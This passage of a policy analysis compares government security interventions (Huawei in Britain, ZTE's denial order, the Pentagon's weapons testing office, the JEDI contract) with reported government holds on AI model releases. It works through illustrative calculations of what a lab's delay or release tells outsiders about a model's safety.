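The NCSC recommended that operators not use Huawei's redesigned 5G equipment. For fibre broadband, where Huawei and Nokia were the only major suppliers, it advised letting Huawei continue for a short period because relying on one company would be even riskier. This exception makes the analysis more believable, since an agency looking for an excuse to ban Huawei would have had little reason to argue for keeping it in broadband.

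The National Security Council, chaired by Prime Minister Boris Johnson, made the decision on 14 July. The UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020) announced a ban on buying new Huawei 5G equipment after 31 December and the removal of all Huawei 5G equipment by the end of 2027. Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, told MPs that the restrictions on Huawei would delay 5G by two to three years in total and cost up to £2 billion.

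The technical case for the removal was weaker than the case for the purchase ban. The NCSC was willing to keep managing the risks of 5G equipment that operators had already installed. It had considered removing Huawei from all fixed and mobile networks, and concluded that this would create risks that "far outweighed" those of keeping the equipment. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted by the New Statesman, said that HCSEC had already vetted the equipment in the network.

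Ministers could answer that the NCSC was mainly warning against replacing a large part of the network quickly, whereas they allowed seven years and removed only 5G equipment. The agency also feared that a later US sanction might stop Huawei from repairing its products. These are fair reasons to replace the equipment eventually, but they do not explain why the government needed a fixed date to remove all of it.

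### Whether Washington made the decision

The Canary's *Trump takes credit for convincing UK to ban China’s Huawei* (2020) quotes Trump as saying "I did this myself, for the most part" about several countries' decisions on Huawei. In 2022 Vince Cable, a former business secretary, said that Britain had banned Huawei "because the Americans told us we should do it", according to The Express Tribune's *UK banned Huawei because of 'US pressure'* (2022). Cable added that the security services had repeatedly told him there was no risk. But he had left office in 2015, five years before the chip rule, so he could not know from those briefings what the NCSC thought in 2020.

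An *Observer* report, reprinted by the Taipei Times (2020), is better evidence. The *Observer* reported that British officials privately told Huawei the ban was partly "geopolitical" and gave the company the impression that the government might revisit it if Trump lost the next election. Officials trying to soften the blow had some reason to blame Washington, but they were closer to the decision than Cable was.

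The NCSC's published reasoning is strong evidence against the idea that it simply gave in to US pressure. US officials had threatened to limit intelligence sharing in the winter, but the agency changed its advice only after the chip rule, and it explained step by step how the rule affected Huawei's products. The Defence Committee accepted this account of the ban, but also thought the government should have begun removing Huawei earlier to protect Britain's alliances, a political reason that ministers could have given openly.

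The Council on Foreign Relations attributes the reversal both to the chip rule and to events since January that had hardened British attitudes towards China, including the Covid-19 crisis and the crackdown in Hong Kong. Many Conservative MPs also wanted a ban. The government might therefore have found another reason to exclude Huawei even if the NCSC had kept to its January advice.

US pressure caused the ban less directly than Trump suggested. American officials had failed to persuade Britain that Huawei was too dangerous, but a US sanction then made Huawei's future products harder to trust. The NCSC would probably have reached a different finding without the sanction, but it could still have been honest, since it was responding to a real change in the equipment.

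Independence is hard to judge here because an outside government that cannot influence the assessors may still be able to change what they are assessing. The NCSC's finding also depended partly on a prediction that the United States would keep tightening its sanctions until they worked. That prediction proved correct within weeks. The UK government's *Factsheet 5* records that the Commerce Department widened the rule in August 2020.

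Later evidence supports the agency's doubts about Huawei's engineering. The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board Annual Report* (2021) found that Huawei had fixed particular faults but had made "no overall improvement" in 2020. The centre had by then moved into a separate company, so the legal obstacle to inspection had been at least partly temporary. Britain kept the ban after Trump lost the November 2020 election, but this is only slight evidence against a political motive, because the new US administration kept the sanctions too.

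### ZTE's settlement and the 2018 denial order

The US case against ZTE began with sanctions violations. In March 2017 the company admitted that it had used US equipment to build telecoms networks in Iran and had made 283 illegal shipments to North Korea. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary of Commerce Wilbur L. Ross, Jr. Announces $1.19 Billion Penalty* (2017) describes how a team of 13 employees destroyed evidence and deleted its own emails every night. ZTE agreed to a penalty of $1.19 billion, with $300 million suspended. BIS, the department's export-control bureau, also suspended a seven-year denial order that it could activate if ZTE broke the agreement.

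ZTE had told BIS that it was disciplining the employees responsible. When BIS asked for proof, the company disclosed that it had paid them full bonuses and had not sent the promised letters of reprimand. BIS activated the denial order on 15 April 2018. Covington's *Department of Commerce Activates Denial Order Against Chinese Telecommunications Company ZTE* (2018) explains that the order cut ZTE off from goods, software and technology under US export control until March 2025.

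ZTE, which employed almost 75,000 people, could not operate for long without American parts. In May it suspended its main operations, and Fortune (2018) reported that it faced possible collapse.

On the evidence, BIS had good grounds for the order. The 2017 agreement set out the penalty, and ZTE had broken the agreement and supplied the proof itself. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018) states that the action was "unrelated to any ongoing trade-related actions". Nothing known about the start of the case contradicts that statement.

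### Trump's intervention

On 13 May, Trump tweeted that he and President Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE "back into business fast". He gave Chinese job losses as the reason and said the Commerce Department "has been instructed to get it done!" According to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by WBUR (2018), officials from different agencies had not discussed the policy with each other beforehand, and it surprised many of Trump's close advisers.

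The White House then said in a statement quoted by WSVN that Trump expected Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross "to exercise his independent judgment". It is hard to see how Ross could do so when the president had already announced the result. The next day Trump linked the rescue to "the larger trade deal" and to his relationship with Xi, in a tweet reproduced by the Alliance for American Manufacturing. On 16 May he wrote that nothing had happened with ZTE "except as it pertains to the larger trade deal".

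Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin led the trade talks and also had a central part in the discussions about ZTE. The *Journal* reported that the administration was using the company to get China to ease tariffs on American farm products, and the president stated this motive himself.

Ross announced a settlement on 7 June. ZTE would pay a $1 billion penalty and put another $400 million in escrow, which the government could take if the company broke the new terms. ZTE also had to replace its board and senior leadership and employ compliance officers, chosen by BIS, for ten years. BIS imposed a new denial order but suspended it for the same period. Ross said, "We still retain the power to shut them down again," according to Fortune's *China’s ZTE to Pay $1.4 Billion U.S. Fine* (2018). The department lifted the ban in July, after ZTE deposited the escrow money.

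These terms were defensible, but Commerce settled them after the president had decided that ZTE would survive. ZTE's offence was lying about compliance, and officials with access to its internal business are well placed to catch it lying again. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018) calls the compliance measures the strictest ever imposed in such a case. A bankrupt company could not have paid the fine or submitted to monitoring, and American suppliers would have lost a large customer. If BIS had proposed the same settlement before Trump's tweet, it might have looked like firm but practical enforcement.

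### The Senate's attempt to restore the ban

Senators from both parties tried to reinstate the April penalties through an amendment to the annual defence bill. Chris Van Hollen, one of the sponsors, told Roll Call (2018) that nobody wanted to bargain with national security "on an ad hoc basis". The Senate passed the bill with the amendment by 85 votes to 10 (Good Morning America, *Senate votes overwhelmingly to reverse White House deal with Chinese telecom ZTE*).

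The House version had no such provision, and negotiators dropped the provision in July. Foreign Policy's *Congress Caves to Trump in Fight Over China’s ZTE* (2018) reports two reasons. The White House had lobbied heavily against it, and congressional budget analysts had calculated that restoring the ban would lose the government $1.3 billion from the fine. A congressional source doubted that the second reason was decisive, because lawmakers could have found the money elsewhere, but it still gave Congress a financial reason to leave ZTE in business. The Senate passed the final bill 87 to 10.

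Congress barred federal agencies from working with ZTE or Huawei in response to a different concern from the one behind the denial order. In a letter published by Senator Tom Cotton's office, the senators had cited intelligence chiefs' concern that Chinese telecoms companies could help Beijing to spy. The denial order punished sanctions violations and false statements, and BIS did not need to show that ZTE's equipment was unsafe. Akin Gump's *Denial of Export Privileges for ZTE* reports that Britain's NCSC made that judgement separately in the same month as the order, when it warned British operators not to use ZTE equipment.

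### What the reversal did to the security claim

The reversal showed that a president could use an export control as a bargaining chip even when BIS had imposed it for sound reasons. It did not disprove the charges against ZTE, since the company had admitted the violations and nobody withdrew the findings. After July 2018, officials could still say that they had imposed a control for reasons unrelated to trade, but they could not assure outsiders that it would stay in place as long as the danger did.

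This makes controls less effective as well as less credible. A company that expects to be rescued has less reason to obey the rules, and its government may put more effort into finding something to trade than into making the company comply. ZTE's penalty should still deter companies, since few would choose to lose $1.4 billion and their entire board, but it does little to change the government's incentive to bargain.

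It also leaves allies unsure how long US controls will last. In its 2020 analysis of Huawei, the NCSC noted that the United States could tighten or remove the Entity List sanctions without warning. BIS therefore had a record of both careful enforcement and political reversal by the time it ordered the restrictions on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### Published reasons and ways out

| | Huawei in Britain | ZTE in the United States |
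|---|---|---|
| Technical or legal finding | The NCSC could not vouch for Huawei's future 5G equipment | ZTE had broken sanctions and lied about disciplining staff |
| What officials published | Yearly oversight reports and a detailed analysis of the chip rule | The grounds for the order and the main settlement terms |
| Who decided | Ministers, after advice from the NCSC | BIS imposed the order, and Trump told Commerce to find a way out |
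| What lifted the restriction | Nothing, and ministers planned an "irreversible path" to removal | Payment, new leadership and monitoring, after Trump intervened in trade talks |

Britain published much better evidence for its finding, and its assessors had a long public record. That record helped most in July 2020, when anyone who suspected the NCSC of inventing a problem could see that it had doubted Huawei's engineering for at least two years.

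Britain did less well on the conditions for ending the restriction. The NCSC had based its new advice on a US chip rule that Washington could change, and it promised to review the advice if circumstances changed. Ministers, however, promised to make the removal of Huawei's equipment irreversible. They could defend this as practical, since operators cannot replace their networks every time US policy shifts. But if the chip rule had been their only reason for the removal, they would have had some cause to say what would happen if the rule ended.

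ZTE's settlement had clearer conditions, and most of them addressed what the company had done wrong. The suspended denial order runs until 2028, so BIS can still punish another violation. The published terms do not show whether BIS would enforce the order during the next trade negotiation.

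## Weapons testing and the JEDI contract: findings kept apart from decisions

In 1983 the US Congress created the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to establish whether new weapons work in the hands of ordinary troops. Officials may not move a major weapon into full-rate production, when factories build it in quantity, until the director has reported on it to the defense secretary and Congress. Officials cannot rewrite the report, but they can still buy the weapon if the report is unfavorable.

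The Pentagon cancelled JEDI, a cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion, in 2021 despite a similar separation between findings and decisions. It had awarded the contract to Microsoft in 2019, and Amazon claimed that it lost because President Trump was hostile towards the company. Nobody proved or refuted this claim.

### An office outside the programmes it tests

Congress created the new office after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed tests. The Senate voted 91 to 5 for it, according to a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026). An officer who runs a weapons programme has a reason to present it well, because the programme can lose its funding after a bad test.

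The director therefore works outside those programmes. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, the president appoints the director with the Senate's consent and without regard to political affiliation. The president can dismiss the director but must tell Congress why. The director and the office's staff are independent of all the officials who buy weapons, and the director can take a concern to the defense secretary without anyone's approval.

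The U.S. Code also sets out how a major weapon gets from testing to full production.

1. The director approves the test plan in writing, including its funding, and decides how many weapons the testers need.
2. Typical military users try the weapon in the field under realistic combat conditions. A computer simulation alone does not count, and the manufacturer's employees may take part only in work they would also do in combat.
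3. The director reports whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.
4. The defence committees of Congress receive the report in "precisely the same form" as the defense secretary, who may attach comments.
5. Only then can officials make the final decision on full production.

The director must judge whether the testing was adequate, so a programme cannot earn a good report by avoiding difficult tests. But the rule has a large gap, because officials may send a weapon into use before the final production decision, and the director then only has to report as soon as practicable.

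### The F-35 report and the production decision

The F-35 is a fighter aircraft that Lockheed Martin builds in three versions: the F-35A for ordinary runways, the F-35B for short take-offs and vertical landings, and the F-35C for aircraft carriers. Testers finished the F-35's initial operational tests in September 2023, and the director's office, known as DOT&E, delivered a classified report on the results in February 2024.

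Bloomberg Law's *Declassified F-35 Report Details Reliability and Security Woes* (2024) quotes the declassified report's conclusion that the fleet's overall reliability "remains below service expectations". It also describes guns that did not shoot straight and unresolved concerns about cyber defence. DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, an unclassified chapter from a later annual report, shows how each version performed against three reliability requirements in fiscal year 2023.

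| Average flying time between | F-35A | F-35B | F-35C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical failures | Well below requirement | Slightly below | Slightly below |
| Removals of parts | Met | Below | Below |
| Unscheduled maintenance | Met | Met | Below |

No version of the aircraft met its requirements for repair times. Critical failures, which make the aircraft unsafe to fly or unable to complete one of its missions, took almost twice as long to repair as the requirement allowed, or longer.

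William LaPlante, the Pentagon's chief weapons buyer, approved full-rate production of the F-35 after a board meeting on 7 March 2024. Rosenberg (2024) quotes him as saying that the F-35 was "stable and agile" and that "all statutory and regulatory requirements have been appropriately addressed". The second statement was true of the testing law, which required a report but did not require it to be favourable.

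It was harder to call the F-35 stable, because in February the test team had halted trials of a software update that kept failing. The armed services were also refusing to accept new F-35s because the mission software did not work properly on the aircraft's upgraded computers. They started taking deliveries again in July, after the programme disabled some combat functions to make the software more reliable. Pilots could use these aircraft for training, but DOT&E did not expect full operational tests of the upgraded version until two years after deliveries began.

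LaPlante still had a reasonable case for approval. Lockheed Martin had already delivered more than 990 F-35s, Breaking Defense reported, and refusing approval would not have repaired any of them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *At Last* called the decision "in some ways moot" because the factories were working close to capacity, though it did let the Pentagon negotiate multiyear contracts. Manufacturing had also improved, and 63% fewer defects got past factory checks in 2023 than in 2016.

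However, approval was a small step only because the report came so late. To complete the tests, the testers needed a simulator that could imitate advanced enemy defences. It was years behind schedule, and production continued in the meantime. *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions*, by the watchdog group POGO, notes that the armed services committees had only brief access to the report. The public saw a redacted version in November 2024, eight months after the decision, because POGO had requested it under the Freedom of Information Act.

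### The same choice at an AI lab

LaPlante could buy the F-35 even if DOT&E did not find it reliable, so he had little reason to press for a better finding. At Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, the executives who decide whether to release a model also have the final say on how risky it is.

If officials press one of these companies to release a model that its staff consider too risky, the simplest way for the chief executive to comply is to conclude that the remaining risk is acceptable. Outsiders then see a finding that supports the release, but cannot tell whether evidence or pressure produced that finding. Under the Pentagon's rule, the chief executive could still release the model, but the staff's unfavourable finding would stay on the record.

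Keeping findings separate from decisions would not be enough for the worst risks. An unreliable F-35 is expensive and can endanger its pilot, but the Pentagon can keep repairing it for decades. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon does the same damage whether or not the lab has published an honest warning. The thresholds in safety frameworks are supposed to prevent a reckless release, whereas a separate finding would only expose it.

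### The staff cuts of May 2025

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that hindered the rapid delivery of weapons. He said the changes would save "more than $300 million per year". He also put the office's senior civilian leaders on leave, ended contractor support within seven days and appointed Carroll Quade, a Navy testing official, to perform the director's duties.

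Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) put the office's previous staff at 82 civilians and 12 military personnel. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 45 authorised civilian positions by January 2026, so the office had recovered some of the positions it lost but was still much smaller than before.

Hegseth's best argument is that delay also leads to deaths, since troops waiting for a thoroughly tested weapon have to fight with an older one. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said that November, as quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Testing did need reform. In December 2025 GAO found that the Pentagon's policies for most major purchases largely failed to involve testers early, when they can catch faults before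 a design is settled. It also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some of DOT&E's processes.

But Hegseth mainly removed testers, which makes it harder to involve them early. The remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on oversight of more weapons, some in fields they did not know well, such as electronic warfare. They lost access to contractor-managed test data for about two months. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or ended. GAO concluded that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults, though it did not identify a case of this.

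Critics also questioned the savings. The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* argues that faulty weapons will cost far more than the cuts save. Ken Calvert, the Republican who chairs the House subcommittee on defence spending, called the decision "surprising", according to Bloomberg (2026). Congress gave the Pentagon 60 days from the passage of its 2026 spending law to report on the effects of the cuts, but the Pentagon had not delivered the report by May. In August, Democratic members of Congress, including Senator Elizabeth Warren, asked Hegseth who had calculated the $300 million and how. His memo contains no calculation that an outsider could check, though the figure may be right.

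Some critics suspect another motive. Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, called it "suspicious" that the Pentagon cut the office before proposing a much larger budget. He pointed to Golden Dome, a planned missile-defence system that he expects to do badly in realistic tests. No public evidence shows that Hegseth wanted to avoid a particular finding, but a smaller office will probably find fewer faults whatever his reasons were.

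Congress had made it awkward for a president to dismiss the director, but had done less to protect the director's staff. Congress has since required the defense secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties. An AI lab's management could weaken its safety testing in the same way, by reassigning the testers without changing any threshold in its framework. Outsiders would have even less warning, because no legislature sets or audits a lab's testing budget.

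### What the office has published since

DOT&E continued to publish unwelcome findings after the cuts. Quade signed its annual report for 2025 in March 2026. 19FortyFive, citing Bloomberg, reports that the office found that the programme for the F-35, the Pentagon's most expensive weapon, had delivered no new combat capability in 2024. The finding is good evidence that the office remained independent on the F-35, but we can infer little from it about weapons that the office no longer has the staff to examine closely.

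On 30 July 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its public website, according to POGO, which has posted its own copies. Readers now need a Defense Department access card. According to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), an official said that foreign adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses.

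Many harmless details can reveal a weakness when someone puts them together. That danger might justify leaving more out of future reports, but it is a poor reason to remove old ones, which any capable adversary could have downloaded years ago. Journalists, taxpayers and soldiers' families are the most likely to lose access. Congress must still receive an unclassified version of each annual report, and Warren and her colleagues argue that Congress always intended the public to see the reports.

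A newer text of the U.S. Code gives the director an additional duty to ensure that testing supports the objectives of the weapons-buying system. Officials could read this as a call for earlier, more useful tests. They could also say that a tester who delays a purchase is failing in that duty, which would give them a legal argument for the kind of pressure the office was designed to resist.

### The JEDI award

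The Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract was meant to have one supplier provide cloud computing to the whole Pentagon for up to ten years. Early suspicions were mainly of favouritism towards Amazon, and Oracle, a competitor, complained that officials with ties to Amazon had influenced the contract. When the Pentagon chose Microsoft on 25 October 2019, Amazon sued, alleging that President Trump or his aides had steered the contract away from it because Trump disliked its chief executive, Jeff Bezos (The Week's *Pentagon IG couldn't rule out White House meddling in huge contract*).

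The claim was plausible because Trump had attacked Amazon in public, and a former aide to Defense Secretary James Mattis wrote that in 2018 the president had told Mattis to "screw Amazon" out of a chance to bid. But Mattis did not recall talking to Trump about the contract, according to Courthouse News. Trump's hostility also does not show that the officials who chose Microsoft acted on it.

The Pentagon's Inspector General, who investigates misconduct in the department, tried to find out whether the White House had influenced the JEDI procurement. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Report on the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) Cloud Procurement* (April 2020) draws on more than 80 interviews and about 32 gigabytes of emails and documents. Investigators interviewed 25 witnesses about White House influence, but the department's lawyers told several of them not to answer questions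 about conversations with the White House. The lawyers cited a "presidential communications privilege", the president's claim to keep such discussions confidential.

After repeated requests, the White House offered written answers that its lawyers would review first, but it did not promise to answer any particular question. The Inspector General declined the offer because investigators could not have asked follow-up questions or known what had been left out. The Inspector General therefore could not determine the full extent of the contacts between the White House and senior defence officials.

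It did find that the officials who evaluated the bids and chose Microsoft had not come under pressure from their superiors. The White House, and even the Pentagon's senior leaders, did not know who most of these officials were. The officials all said they had felt no outside influence, including from Trump's public remarks. Their anonymity is better evidence than their denials, because it is difficult to pressure people you cannot identify, and an official who had given in would have had reason to deny it.

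The Inspector General checked whether officials followed the rules but did not judge whether Microsoft's bid was better than Amazon's, so the Pentagon overstated the report's findings when it called the report a vindication (Federal News Network). Investigators also could not ask about the conversations most likely to settle the matter. A president has a legitimate interest in confidential advice, so the refusal to discuss them is not evidence of guilt, but it prevented the department from clearing itself.

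### How an unproven claim outlasted the contract

A federal court had already stopped work on JEDI on 13 February 2020 because the judge thought Amazon would probably show that the Pentagon had wrongly evaluated one part of Microsoft's bid. She did not find that Trump had influenced the award. The Pentagon reconsidered the bids and chose Microsoft again that September.

Amazon's claim of political bias was still before the court. In January 2021 the Pentagon warned Congress that if the judge let the claim proceed, the lawsuit could last long enough to put the contract's future in doubt. In April the judge refused to dismiss the claim, so Amazon could seek evidence from senior officials, and possibly from the former president, about the conversations the Inspector General had been unable to examine.

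The Pentagon cancelled JEDI on 6 July 2021, saying that its needs had changed and the contract no longer met them. This was partly true, because cloud technology had advanced in the three years since the Pentagon invited bids, and many people had doubted from the start that it should rely on one supplier. But the department had been defending the same contract only months earlier. It most likely gave up because it faced the prospect of years in court, which it would have faced even if Trump had never interfered.

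Amazon benefited from its claim without having to prove it. Microsoft lost a contract it may have won fairly, and the armed forces waited longer for a cloud service they said they urgently needed. The government was responsible for much of the delay, because the president's remarks had made the allegation of bias credible and his lawyers had withheld evidence that might have rebutted it. A rule that let any losing bidder halt a contract by alleging bias would still be unworkable.

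In December 2022 the Pentagon awarded JEDI's successor, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The four companies compete for individual orders worth up to $9 billion in total. A president who disliked one of them could still try to steer orders elsewhere, but no single decision would shut that company out for a decade. This made the question of favouritism less important, though the department never answered it.

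### A lab accused of giving in

An AI lab would find it harder than the Pentagon did to answer a claim of political influence. The Pentagon could at least show that the people who compared the bids had no ties to the White House. A lab's chief executive has the final say on the company's risk assessment and also deals directly with senior officials, as OpenAI's Sam Altman did before the release of GPT-5.6. The lab therefore could not offer the same defense if critics alleged that it had softened a finding to please the government.

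The relevant messages might also stay secret, since the lab could call them commercially sensitive and the government could call them classified. In the 2026 dispute over the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, officials' public remarks and internal memos gave a court evidence of their motives. A private request that a lab quietly accepts is unlikely to produce either kind of evidence.

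If the chief executive makes both the finding and the decision, outsiders can't tell a finding free of political influence from one that officials dictated. An honest lab therefore has as much reason as its critics to want someone else to make the finding.

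## What a delay or a release tells outsiders in these cases

A lab's delay is weaker evidence that its model is dangerous when a government hold could have caused it, and a release is weaker evidence that the model is safe when the lab was under pressure to release it. A short calculation shows how much weaker the evidence is.

### The cases side by side

The table briefly answers the five questions about political motive for every case, including the delays that the labs announced themselves.

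| Case | Does the reason fit the evidence? | Did officials treat like products alike? | Did they follow the usual procedure? | Who decided? | Do the conditions for ending it fit the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 order | Partly, but weaker models could do the same tasks | Not at first, though OpenAI faced a request two weeks later | No known precedent | Commerce secretary | Partly, but the government also gained wider access |
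| GPT-5.6 request | Hard to tell without a published standard | Broadly, since Anthropic had also faced limits | None existed yet | White House offices and commerce secretary | Unknown |
| Pentagon and Anthropic | Weakly, though judges disagreed | No | No, the contract negotiator wrote the risk assessment | President and defense secretary | No, officials wanted new contract terms |
| Labs' own delays, autumn 2026 | Plausibly, but the labs published few results | Unclear, since GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale | Neither lab cited a threshold | The companies | The companies judge for themselves |
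| Plan B | Only for the youngest girls | No | No | Acting head of the drug centre, later the health secretary | Poorly, since the FDA also stalled a narrower application |
| Covid-19 vaccines | Partly, but the target date was an election | Yes, one rule for every company | The FDA did, while the White House held up its guidance | The FDA, under pressure | Yes, two months of safety data |
| Huawei in Britain | Yes for new equipment, less so for removing old | Unclear, since no rival faced the same inspections | Yes | Ministers, after technical advice | No way back |
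| ZTE | Yes for the ban, no for the rescue | No close comparison | Yes for the ban, no for the rescue | Export officials, then the president | Mostly, but trade talks set the timing |
| F-35 production | Partly, since reliability was below requirements | No close comparison | Yes, though the test report came late | Chief weapons buyer | Not applicable |
| JEDI | Nobody proved bias | Unclear, since investigators did not compare the bids | Mostly | Officials unknown to the White House | Not applicable |

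Politicians or their appointees made most of these decisions, including the one on Huawei, where the technical finding was sound. Knowing who decided therefore doesn't help outsiders much in telling good interventions from bad ones. Comparing decisions on similar products is more useful, as the Plan B dispute showed, but there are still too few federal decisions on AI models to do this.

Officials in the AI cases also had few procedures they could have violated. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements on stopping an AI system, and none fully specified when a stopped system may run again. Perez regards the staged return of Fable and Mythos as an example of the orderly reopening that such rules do not adequately cover.

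### A worked example

Suppose labs build 1,000 models and 20% of them are unsafe. By following their frameworks, the labs stop 80% of the unsafe models and mistakenly stop 5% of the safe ones. These numbers are invented, because nobody knows the real ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), frameworks typically set no explicit quantitative risk thresholds, and no standardised external audits check whether labs follow them.

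With no government involvement:

- The labs stop 160 of the 200 unsafe models and 40 of the 800 safe ones. The chance that a delayed model is unsafe is 160 ÷ 200, or 80%.
- They release the other 40 unsafe models and 760 safe ones. The chance that a released model is unsafe is 40 ÷ 800, or 5%.

Suppose the government also holds back 30% of all models, chosen at random. This makes no difference for models the labs had already stopped. Of the models the labs would have released, the government holds back 12 unsafe ones (30% of 40) and 228 safe ones (30% of 760).

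- The delayed models now include 172 unsafe ones (160 + 12) and 268 safe ones (40 + 228). The chance that a delayed model is unsafe falls to 172 ÷ 440, or about 39%.
- The released models include 28 unsafe ones and 532 safe ones. The chance that a released model is unsafe is 28 ÷ 560, which is still 5%, because random holds remove the same share of safe and unsafe models.

In the final case, pressure replaces the holds and forces labs to release 30% of the models they would have stopped. That is 60 models, of which 48 are unsafe and 12 are safe.

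- The labs still delay 112 unsafe models and 28 safe ones. The chance that a delayed model is unsafe is 112 ÷ 140, or 80% as before.
- They release 88 unsafe models (40 + 48) and 772 safe ones (760 + 12). The chance that a released model is unsafe doubles to 88 ÷ 860, or about 10%.

Holds therefore make a delay less informative to outsiders, and pressure to release does the same to a release. Pressure to release is more dangerous because it raises the number of unsafe models that reach the public from 40 to 88, while allowing the release of only 12 more safe ones. Random holds lower the number of unsafe releases from 40 to 28 but delay 228 safe models.

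A government hold does less damage to credibility when outsiders know about it. If they know that only the government stopped a model, the chance that it is unsafe is 12 ÷ 240, or 5%, the same as for any model the lab was willing to release. OpenAI gave outsiders this information when it named the government as the reason for limiting GPT-5.6.

### Delays with other causes

Labs also delay models for commercial reasons. *Real Option AI* (2025) describes a common pattern in which a company goes quiet, issues a few small updates, goes quiet again and then launches a much bigger release. If labs delayed a random 10% of their models for these reasons, the chance that a delayed model is unsafe would fall from 80% to about 59%, even without any government involvement.

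A limited release is even harder to classify. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) simulates a lab's choice between releasing a model to everyone and giving it to defenders first, while attackers have only the previous generation. Giving defenders a head start was the best choice in 80% to 95% of runs, depending on the model. The figure was highest for the move from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, which brought the largest gain in attacking ability.

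A lab may therefore have good reason to limit a powerful model that has passed all the lab's tests. According to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon, then its most powerful model, from the public in September 2026. Without knowing more, outsiders should treat such a decision as evidence that the model is powerful, but only weak evidence that its safeguards failed.

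### Holds on disfavoured companies

Officials may aim political holds at companies they dislike. Suppose one such company builds half of the 1,000 models, and the government holds 60% of that company's models and nobody else's. The government still holds 30% of models overall.

The disliked company stops 80 unsafe models and 20 safe ones itself, and the government's holds add 12 unsafe and 228 safe ones. Of this company's 340 delayed models, 92 are unsafe, or about 27%. For every other company, the share is still 80%. Outsiders who don't know which company is disliked would apply the average of 39% to all of them, so they would worry too much about the disliked company's delayed models and too little about the others'.

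In 2026 the administration's quarrel with Anthropic was public, so outsiders could make this adjustment. They would find it harder if a company's dispute with officials was private. Favoured companies may face different pressure, such as to release a model early for a government customer, so their releases are not necessarily more trustworthy.

### Governments that know more than the labs

A competent government can do better than holding models at random, because it may have intelligence about attackers or better tests than the labs do. Suppose the labs would have released 40 unsafe models and 760 safe ones, and the government catches 70% of the unsafe models and mistakenly holds 10% of the safe ones. Then 12 unsafe models and 684 safe ones reach the public. The chance that a released model is unsafe falls from 5% to about 2%, which is a strong argument for government review.

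Delays still become harder to interpret. The government adds 28 unsafe models and 76 safe ones to those the labs stopped, so the chance that a delayed model is unsafe falls from 80% to 188 ÷ 304, or about 62%. Among models the labs have cleared, safe ones outnumber unsafe ones by 19 to 1, so even a good test flags mostly safe models. To keep the figure at 80%, the government would have to hold four unsafe models for every safe one. That would require it to be 76 times (4 × 19) as likely to hold an unsafe model as a safe one, and few tests are that accurate.

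How much a hold improves safety depends on whether the government's test can distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. This was the substance of Anthropic's complaint about the Fable order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argues that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow jailbreaks, so a standard requiring recall over a single one would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the logic is right, because outsiders cannot learn which models are unsafe from a test that every model fails.

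### Labs that rely on the government's check

A lab might also take less care if it expects the government to catch its mistakes. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a similar problem as a game between two companies. A creator builds a general-purpose AI system and decides how safe to make it. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use and can make it safer. Safer products earn more, and the two companies share the revenue.

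An example, again with invented numbers, shows how a weak safety rule can make a product less safe. Each company earns 2 for every unit of safety in the final product, and adding x units costs it x². Without a rule, each does best by adding one unit, so the product has two. Now a regulator requires the specialist to deliver a product with at least 1.6 units. If the creator adds nothing, the specialist has to add all 1.6 units itself. The creator then earns 3.2 at no cost, which is more than the 3 it made before (4 in earnings minus 1 in costs). The specialist still makes a small profit, so it stays in business, and the product has 1.6 units of safety instead of 2.

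Unlike the specialist in this game, who has to repair the product, a government tester can only hold an AI model, and a hold costs the lab money. That gives a lab more reason to be careful than the creator has. There is also no public evidence that labs became less careful in 2026, and Anthropic made its safeguards stricter after the government intervened.

If labs did relax, however, holds would change what outsiders can infer from a release. The last two rows below assume that labs stop only half of the unsafe models instead of 80%.

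| Situation | Chance a delayed model is unsafe | Chance a released model is unsafe | Unsafe models released per 1,000 built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks alone | 80% | 5% | 40 |
| Random holds | 39% | 5% | 28 |
| Pressure to release | 80% | 10% | 88 |
| Well-informed holds | 62% | 2% | 12 |
| Random holds, less careful labs | 33% | 12% | 70 |
| Well-informed holds, less careful labs | 59% | 4% | 30 |

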